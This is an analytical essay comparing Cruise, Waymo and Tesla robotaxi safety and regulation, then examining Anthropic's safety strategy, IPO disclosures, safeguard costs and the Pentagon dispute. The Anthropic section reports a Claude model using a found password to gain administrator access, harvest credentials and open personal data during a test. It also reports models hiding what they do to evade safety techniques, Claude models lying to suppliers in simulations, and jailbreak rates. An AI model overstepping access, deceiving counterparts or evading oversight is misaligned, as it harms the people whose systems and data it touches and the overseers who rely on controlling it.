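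In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive without a person inside, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge for rides. Cruise had both permissions for part of San Francisco by June 2022, before Waymo did. In August 2023 the commission let both companies charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its San Francisco fleet at the DMV's request but kept expanding in other cities.

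On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. According to the DMV's suspension order, the Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and was programmed to leave the traffic lane after one.

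Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the order, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported that staff had tried to play all of it, but that poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing the end. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but the staff at the meetings did not mention it. The firm blamed bad judgement and hostility to regulators, and did not find a plan to deceive.

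Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In November 2024 it admitted to the Department of Justice that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless rides nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

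Cruise and Waymo differed more clearly in their conduct as developers than in their crash statistics, which don't show on their own that Cruise's cars were worse. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) analyzes the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. It counts 41 driverless Cruise crashes and 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. It classifies the Cruise car as the main or possible main contributor in 22 percent of its crashes, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. Chance could easily explain that difference, and Cruise published too little about its mileage to calculate a crash rate.

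### Why losing a permit costs more than damages

Cruise paid the utilities commission $112,500, NHTSA $1.5 million and the Justice Department $500,000. Newspapers put its settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million, which brings the total to about $10 million to $14 million. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving the robotaxi business, or more than $80 million a month, which is about six to eight times that total.

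A regulator's power to shut down a company therefore changes which precautions are worth paying for. Suppose a company worth $5 billion could spend $20 million to remove a 1 percent chance of a crash like Cruise's. If the crash would cost $14 million in damages and fines, the expected loss is $140,000, far less than the cost of the precaution. If the regulator would also shut the company down, the expected loss rises to about $50 million, and the precaution is worth buying.

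A penalty this large also gives a company more reason to hide a crash. It encourages honesty only if regulators are likely to discover the concealment and treat it as a separate offence, as the DMV did.

GM had other reasons to leave besides the suspension. Cruise was already losing billions of dollars a year, and GM cited the time and money needed to grow the business and stronger competition. But a single crash had ended a robotaxi programme before, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Teoh and colleagues name that crash and Cruise's as the two that damaged public confidence and shut programmes down.

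### Waymo's and Tesla's approaches

Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and drive on streets the company has already mapped. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras, without lidar. If the cameras fail in glare or fog, a Waymo has other sensors to fall back on, but those sensors add to the cost of the car.

Neither company publishes the cost of a working robotaxi. In 2021 Waymo's chief executive compared the cost of an equipped car to that of a Mercedes S-Class, which then sold for over $100,000. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has said its two-seat Cybercab will cost less than $30,000. Waymo is trying to close the gap by using a newer vehicle, the Ojai, with 13 cameras instead of 29. About 300 were in service in August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

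The cost gap is modest when spread over many rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing about 51,000 Waymo rides a day in California in September. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reprints Bloomberg's estimates, which put more than 2,100 Waymo cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Dividing the rides by the cars gives about 24 rides per car per day. If a Waymo costs $100,000 more than a Tesla and lasts five years at that pace, the difference comes to about $2.30 a ride.

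Fares differ by much more. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found that around the end of 2025 an average ride in the San Francisco Bay Area cost $19.69 with Waymo, $17.47 with Uber and $8.17 with Tesla. Tesla had to pay a human driver out of that fare, so it was probably selling below cost. Waymo's riders paid slightly more than Uber's, perhaps as much for privacy or novelty as for safety.

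Waymo has carried the public without a driver since 2020. Its cars can request information from remote staff in confusing situations. Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. By August 2026 the Austin fleet seemed to be running without these employees, according to Bonk (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Tesla's remote staff may do more than give advice. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla crash reported as a remote operator collision.

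Waymo remains much larger. The table draws on Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026), Waymo's safety data, and Suvrat Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* and *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | About 4,000 to 4,500 (October 2026) | Over 1,300 (December 2026, crowd-sourced count) |
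| Area | 15 US metropolitan areas | Eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus the Bay Area with human drivers |
| Distance | 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 | 10 million "autonomous" miles by December 2026 |

Tesla did not say whether its 10 million miles include supervised driving. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the company had claimed just over one million unsupervised miles at its Cybercab event in early September.

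### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo did most of the studies itself, but Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. The table shows how much lower Waymo's rates were, with 95 percent confidence limits in brackets for some results.

| Study | Driverless miles | Compared with | Waymo's result |
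|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2024 | 7.1 million | Human crash records | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer with injuries |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes (60 to 75%), 81% fewer with injuries (68 to 89%) |
| Waymo, 2025 | 56.7 million | Local human drivers | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (87 to 99%) |
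| Waymo, 2026 | 271.3 million | Local human drivers, weighted by where Waymo drives | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the 7.1-million-mile study, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the insurance study. The intersection result comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

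The newest data imply that Waymo had about three crashes involving a death or serious injury, and that human drivers would have had about 58. Because Waymo's count is small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent.

The IIHS study partly answers the objection that Waymo evaluates its own safety. However, Teoh and colleagues relied on the mileage Waymo publishes, and they had to judge from short descriptions which incidents a person would have reported. They included the doubtful cases, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

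The choice of comparison group matters more. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The IIHS figure covers the wider urban area without either adjustment. Waymo's rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90 percent below its own benchmark but only 47 percent below the IIHS one.

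Waymo's cars also drive on easier roads in some respects. The comparisons exclude freeways for both sides, but nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The cars also keep to city streets mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results may not carry over to freeways or snow. Waymo's use of newer vehicles explains little of the difference in safety, since its injury claims were still 90 percent lower than those of recent human-driven models.

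Waymo's injury figures also look better because many of its cars have nobody inside who could be hurt. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. Hubbard reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If that held everywhere, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be about 1.3 per million miles with a passenger, which is still about 65 percent below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77.

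Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether Waymo reduces deaths. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to measure its effect on deaths.

### What Tesla has published

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not the miles they drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that crash counts alone cannot rank companies, because a larger fleet has more chances to crash.

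Tesla's occasional mileage claims allow rough estimates of its crash rate. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in Austin over about 800,000 miles by mid-January, when most of the cars still had an employee on board. Human drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, including minor collisions, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), so they would have had about four crashes over the same distance. With only 14 crashes, Tesla's true rate could be about two to six times the human rate.

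How Tesla compares with human drivers depends largely on how serious its 14 crashes were. Human drivers would have had 1.6 police-reported crashes over the same distance. Teoh and colleagues judged 22 percent of the incidents in their sample serious enough to report to the police. At that share, about three of Tesla's crashes would qualify, and human drivers would have at least that many by chance about one time in five. Tesla's share is probably higher, though, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents just before the Austin service opened.

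Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* that Tesla claimed in July to have driven that distance without a notable incident. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, average human drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over the same distance, with about a 30% chance of having none. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab crashed eight times in its first two months, but a crash rate can't be calculated without its mileage. The evidence so far suggests that Tesla's cars crash more often than Waymo's, but it is too limited to show by how much.

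### Where Waymo's lead came from

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and had years to improve its cars before it needed to earn money from them. It also had investors willing to wait, and raised $16 billion in February 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) reports a further $5 billion in debt financing.

Cruise also had billions of dollars, and it charged for driverless rides in San Francisco before Waymo did. Capital and an early start were therefore not enough for success. Any first-mover advantage among riders is probably weak, since they can switch by opening another app.

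Much of Waymo's lead over Tesla comes from permits. More than half of Waymo's cars are in California, where Tesla must keep a person in the driver's seat. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions. Bloomberg estimated in September that Waymo had at least 700 cars in those two states. Tesla has over 1,300 in all, so it may already have more there than Waymo.

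Waymo's safety record helped it keep its permits. Its cars have also made serious mistakes. They passed stopped school buses in Austin, which led to a recall in December 2025, and one hit a 9-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Regulators investigated but let the service continue. Cruise might have survived too if it had fully reported the dragging, although its victim's injuries were far worse than the child's. An early start and patient investors made Waymo's service possible, and its safety and candour then let it keep growing after Cruise had to stop. There is little evidence that riders chose Waymo for its crash record.

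### Why chatbots are different

The harm done by a robotaxi crash is much easier to trace than the harm done by a chatbot's flattery, because the injured person knows what hit them and the car's cameras record it.

Crashes are also easy to count, and police records show how often human drivers have them. Chatbots have no agreed equivalent of crashes per million miles, and no similar records exist for the advice people get from friends.

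Finally, a robotaxi service is local, so California could stop Cruise's driverless cars on its streets without any other government's agreement. A chatbot can serve users in California from a data centre elsewhere, and copies of an open-weight model keep running after its developer has lost permission to offer it. A regulator issuing permits for chatbots would therefore need ways to detect harm and enforce a suspension, which the DMV already had for robotaxis.

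Waymo outlasted Cruise, but Cruise was displaced because it lost a permit, not because of any term in the inequality. Waymo has not displaced Tesla, which keeps c low by using cheaper cars and competes mainly where permits are easier to get.

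## Anthropic and its cheaper rivals

California could take Cruise's cars off the road because they needed permits, but chatbots in the United States don't need one. A developer that wants safer chatbots to prevail has to win customers itself or get its competitors to copy it. Anthropic has tried to do both since 2021, when Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it with five others after leaving OpenAI partly over its approach to safety.

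### The race to the top

Anthropic's company values include starting a "race to the top on safety", in which developers have to compete to build the safest systems. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" in Claude's constitution, which describes how its models should behave. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the reasoning that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

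For the bet to succeed, Anthropic first has to build models that sell, because rivals have little reason to study a company without customers. Buyers then have to reward its safety, or at least put up with it. Finally, rivals have to copy Anthropic's practices as well as its slogans. The strategy is meant to get them to imitate mostly its conduct as a developer, such as how it tests a model and when it holds one back.

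The founders also tried to protect the company from its shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily force Anthropic to cut safety spending, though they also can't force it to be careful.

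### Sales and the November flotation

In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus that American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in that amount in the first half of the year, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts 11,900 businesses that each bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

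Growth then slowed. The third-quarter figures below come from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 147% | 19% |
| Third | $16.8 billion | 45% | 11% |

The adjusted margin leaves out some costs, including the shares Anthropic gives its employees. Under standard accounting rules, Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half, but $72.4 billion of that came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into its shares.

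Press reports put OpenAI's revenue at $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three times Anthropic's. By June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, but warned that the lead could be brief because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. Google's parent company doesn't report what it earns from Gemini, so a full comparison isn't possible.

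On November 19, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each in what the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering on record. Investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion by the end of the day. It already had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can afford more safety work than Shleifer's struggling factory owner could.

Anthropic has also committed to spending heavily on computing. Tully counts $630 billion in agreements, 70 percent of which the company cannot cancel. That share, $441 billion, is more than six years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. If Anthropic stopped releasing models for a year, its customers could leave, but it would still owe the money.

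### What Claude costs

Claude is usually an expensive choice. The table shows list prices at the end of 2025 for a million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and the cost of a job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000.

| Model | Reading | Writing | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | $3.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14.00 | $3.15 |
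| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | $0.60 | $2.50 | $0.85 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | $0.28 | $0.42 | $0.32 |

Part of this gap remains among newer models. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task.

Safety explains very little of the price difference between Claude and open-weight models such as Kimi. Anyone with enough hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so hosts compete on price, and the best of these models are some months behind the leading ones. A business that switches from Claude to Kimi cuts its bill by almost 90%, and it would still switch if Anthropic removed every safeguard and passed on the savings.

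Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, adds that some buyers think open-weight models are safer because a company can run one on its own computers and keep its data there. But a criminal can also run one and remove its safeguards, which puts other people at risk.

### Why businesses buy Claude

*What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company's focus on safety reassures corporate buyers. He may well be right about safety that protects the buyer, such as an assistant's resistance to instructions a stranger has hidden in an email. Businesses will pay for this as they pay for other kinds of reliability.

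But an insurance company that uses Claude to process claims gains nothing directly when Claude refuses to help someone design a pathogen. So b in the inequality is positive for reliability but close to zero for protecting strangers, unless the buyer cares about protecting them for moral reasons or fears for its reputation.

Usage data suggest that most buyers choose Claude for programming. In December 2025 OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed 100 trillion tokens of use. More than 80 percent of the work that OpenRouter's users gave Claude was programming or other technical work. Across models, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. These are correlations, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch models, but the data do record what people actually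 did.

Quality can justify a higher price. In November, Epoch AI graded six models on tasks from its own research. Fable 5.2 scored about 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

Anthropic's slower third quarter also suggests that buyers did not come mainly for safety. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to several Claude models that users disliked and to a strong new model from OpenAI. Buyers who came mainly for safety should have cared less about a few disappointing models. However, he also mentions a seasonal dip and a dispute over data that did concern safety.

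To detect misuse, Anthropic wanted to keep records of what customers did with its most capable models. Stolen passwords, for example, are hard to notice without watching for unusual activity. But many businesses insist on zero data retention, meaning that the developer stores nothing. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise, worked out between Anthropic and more than 100 customers, to keep the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention, which presumably made some misuse harder to catch.

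This is better evidence than a survey because customers had to choose between their own privacy and a safeguard that also protects others. Many chose privacy, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to keep those customers.

### Why a safer model is hard to recognise

A buyer can compare two models' coding skill in an afternoon by giving both the same 50 tasks. Comparing how often they cause a disaster takes far longer. Suppose one company's agent causes a serious data leak once every 1,000 years of use by a customer, and a safer rival's agent causes one every 2,000 years. Over five years, a business has a 99.5 percent chance of seeing no leak with the first agent and a 99.75 percent chance with the second.

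Even researchers with access to every customer's records would struggle to show a difference in leaks between the agents. For an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, they would need to observe about 68 leaks, which would take about 45,000 years of customer use for each agent. Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers would need almost four years to supply that much use, but the company replaces its models every few months.

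Customers notice Claude's refusals much more easily than the benefits of its safeguards, which are usually invisible. When Claude declines a request, the customer can immediately try it on a rival.

Reliable direct tests of a model's character could help, but Anthropic expects that its ability to measure alignment may decline, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding what they are doing. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got past them.

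Admissions like these are more believable than advertising, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one admission, that during a security test a Claude model used a password it had found to gain administrator access to a real outside system. The model then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models involved in such incidents had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

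Disclosure can also hurt Anthropic. Lansing quotes the company's complaint that regulators have used its disclosures to examine it more closely than less open competitors, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that it fears retaliation for its public stance. A prospectus only has to cover risks to investors, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus for everyone else. In the inequality, investors need to know λ·h, the part of the harm that Anthropic might have to pay for, while the public needs to know h, the whole harm.

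### What airlines learned about advertising safety

Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). For example, a buyer who hears that a chatbot has blackmailed someone may avoid all chatbots.

A shared reputation weakens the reward for being careful. If a safety project cost $40 million and prevented $100 million in industry losses from damaged trust, a developer with 30 percent of the market would recover only $30 million, so it would not pay for the project alone. It would have good reason to give its safety research to competitors, though, since their accidents would drive away its customers too.

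Gioino thinks Amodei makes the problem worse by talking about danger. She compares him with airlines, which learned to keep safety out of their advertising. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s they avoided pictures of mountains, open water, night flying and even maintenance, because these might make people think of crashes. Pan Am did advertise its security in the 1980s, during a wave of terrorist threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. A New York jury later found the airline guilty of wilful misconduct over its security.

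Pan Am's campaign failed partly because it chose an unwise subject and partly because its security didn't match its promises. Geoff Ralston, who runs a fund that invests in AI safety companies, draws a different lesson from flying in *How profits can drive AI safety*, arguing that people board planes without a second thought because engineers spent decades making them safe. His fund has a stake in AIUC, the start-up that insures AI agents, so he would profit if buyers agreed with him. Even he doubts that markets can deal with the worst dangers, such as AI that escapes human control.

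Polls show that Americans distrust AI, but not that Amodei's warnings caused it. He thinks people distrust AI because the industry hasn't yet delivered the cures and other benefits it promised. The warnings don't seem to have put off business customers, since Anthropic's revenue rose about fourteenfold in a year while he was giving them. Unlike an airline passenger worried about dying in a crash, a manager who buys a coding assistant probably regards a global catastrophe as someone else's responsibility.

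### What safeguards cost

Anthropic has published unusually precise figures for one safeguard, its constitutional classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material such as instructions for chemical weapons. In tests it reported in January 2025, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's rules) from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. But they added 23.7 percent to the computing power Claude needed, and Claude refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. A year later, a redesigned version added only about 1 percent to computing needs and wrongly refused 0.05 percent of requests.

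The saving is large at Anthropic's size. The company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. If all of that had been spent answering customers, the first version would have added $1.3 billion in costs, equal to about 60 percent of the quarter's adjusted profit. The second would have added $56 million, or 2.5 percent of that profit. Engineers can therefore shrink c, although some customers are affected more than the average. For example, a virologist with a legitimate question is far more likely to be refused than an accountant is.

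In October 2026, Moonshot, Kimi's developer, tried a different safeguard by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, doubling its failure rate. It also made the model less useful to people who defend computer systems. But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33 percent, so the new one is still much better at hacking. Moonshot also published the weights in November, so anyone with the skill can now try to train the model on the missing material.

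The loss doesn't seem to have hurt Kimi's general ability, since in early December it led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, small models trained without dangerous biology material also did as well on other subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out, because programmers need much of it to write secure code.

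Enforcing rules against customers costs more than either method. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage policies, according to Nolan's account of the filing. That share of the first nine months' revenue is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic's rules cover much more than dangerous uses, so only part of this is the cost of protecting other people. A laxer competitor could still pick up the customers Anthropic turns away.

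Delay could be the largest cost. Anthropic earned about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. If a new model would raise sales by 10 percent, delaying it a month for extra testing would cost $560 million, ten times the quarterly cost of the newer classifiers in the calculation above.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic had once promised to accept that cost. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out safety levels modelled on those of biology laboratories. If a model became too capable for Anthropic's existing safeguards, the company would stop training or releasing such models until it had adequate ones.

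In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. Anthropic also argued that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had not produced the rules it had hoped for, and that one company alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It replaced the promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports.

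The racing models differ on how much influence Anthropic gave up. Gan's model supports Anthropic's view that one company's restraint achieves little, but the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues does not. In practice, the promise may never have had much influence, because OpenAI and Google kept releasing AI models while it was in force.

Time reported that Anthropic would still delay a model if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. These conditions may rarely both hold. Epoch's index put Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra almost level in November, and when two companies are nearly tied, each can decide that it isn't in the lead.

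Amodei returned to the subject in September in an essay urging the industry to slow down. Kelly (2026), in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*, reports that he told a conference Anthropic should improve its own practices and then help set standards for everyone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI echoed his call online. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if others do. Anthropic has therefore lobbied for rules that also bind its competitors.

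### The critics inside and outside

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the main charge, that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but "races to build it first". The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want faster progress. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, but whether the charge is true doesn't depend on who makes it. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI do its research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

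Anthropic's answer is that building such systems is a calculated bet, because if others will build them anyway, a careful company should be among the first. But any developer could make this argument, whether or not it was more careful than the rest. The bet helps only if Anthropic behaves differently once it leads. Its models do not clearly behave better than its rivals' models, since Claude models lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' simulated markets while GPT-6 Astra did not.

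Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases. Axios did not conduct a survey, so "many" could mean a small share of the staff.

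Employees, though, may have more influence than customers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that staff who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt it had abandoned that mission. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Better pay prospects and the company's fast growth could explain some of that difference. If Anthropic's reputation for safety also explains some of it, that reputation helps the company hire the people who make Claude good at coding, and so reduces the cost gap.

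### What rivals copied

Anthropic's scaling policy is the practice its rivals are most likely to have copied. OpenAI published a similar document in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to write such policies. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies with such policies by 2025.

Anthropic was not the only influence on the companies that adopted safety policies after it did. The research group METR had helped to develop the idea, and the British government asked leading developers for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Some of the later companies may have been responding to governments rather than following Anthropic. Similarly, OpenAI introduced stricter protections against biological weapons in July 2025, after Anthropic had done so with a new model in May, but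 it may not have been following Anthropic, because both companies' models were becoming capable enough to need the protections at about the same time.

Copying can also weaken standards. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Anthropic gave much the same argument for its change in February 2026. Each company's policy now depends partly on how careful the others are, so one reckless developer could lower the standard for all of them.

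The best evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals would be one of them adopting a costly safeguard soon after losing customers to Anthropic, without pressure from a government. Moonshot gave up some hacking ability, but it had its own reasons to worry about misuse, and there is no sign that it was following Anthropic's example. The practice that rivals most clearly share with Anthropic is publishing safety plans, which costs much less than delaying a model.

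Anthropic overtook its largest rival in sales but did not displace it. Other developers copied Anthropic's cheaper safety practices, while Anthropic gave up its most expensive one. The term c determined the outcome because Claude's skill at coding outweighed its higher price, while k·b was small for safeguards that protect other people.

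## The Pentagon dispute: customers and government respond to a refusal

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes. Within days, consumers and the government responded in opposite ways. The refusal concerned the developer's conduct, specifically what Anthropic would let a buyer do with its model.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic had supplied the military since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

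In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 to allow certain uses of AI, starting with mass surveillance of Americans. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

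The second was fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved. Amodei did not object to them in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he said today's models were too unreliable to control them.

The Pentagon replied that it wanted neither. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department only wanted AI for "all lawful purposes" and that Anthropic's limits could endanger military operations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that officials also complained of grey areas. The argument was therefore mostly about who would decide what was allowed, because a supplier could later claim that an operation broke the limits in its contract.

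Officials had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would keep Claude out of military work. They had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and said that military contractors could not do any business with the company, even outside their military work. Anthropic received formal notice of the label on March 4, and two days later the Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude.

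### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract within hours. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI claimed its contract had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also said it had asked the government to offer other developers the same terms and had opposed the label on Anthropic.

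The contract's wording was weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. It allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out AI control of autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. It banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not mention the purchased records that worried Amodei. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) complained that the company offered no proof.

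OpenAI replied that the contract locked in current laws and policies, so relaxing them later would not let the Pentagon use the models more freely. It also relied on practical controls. It would keep its models in the cloud and off devices such as drones, run its own safety filters, and involve staff with security clearance.

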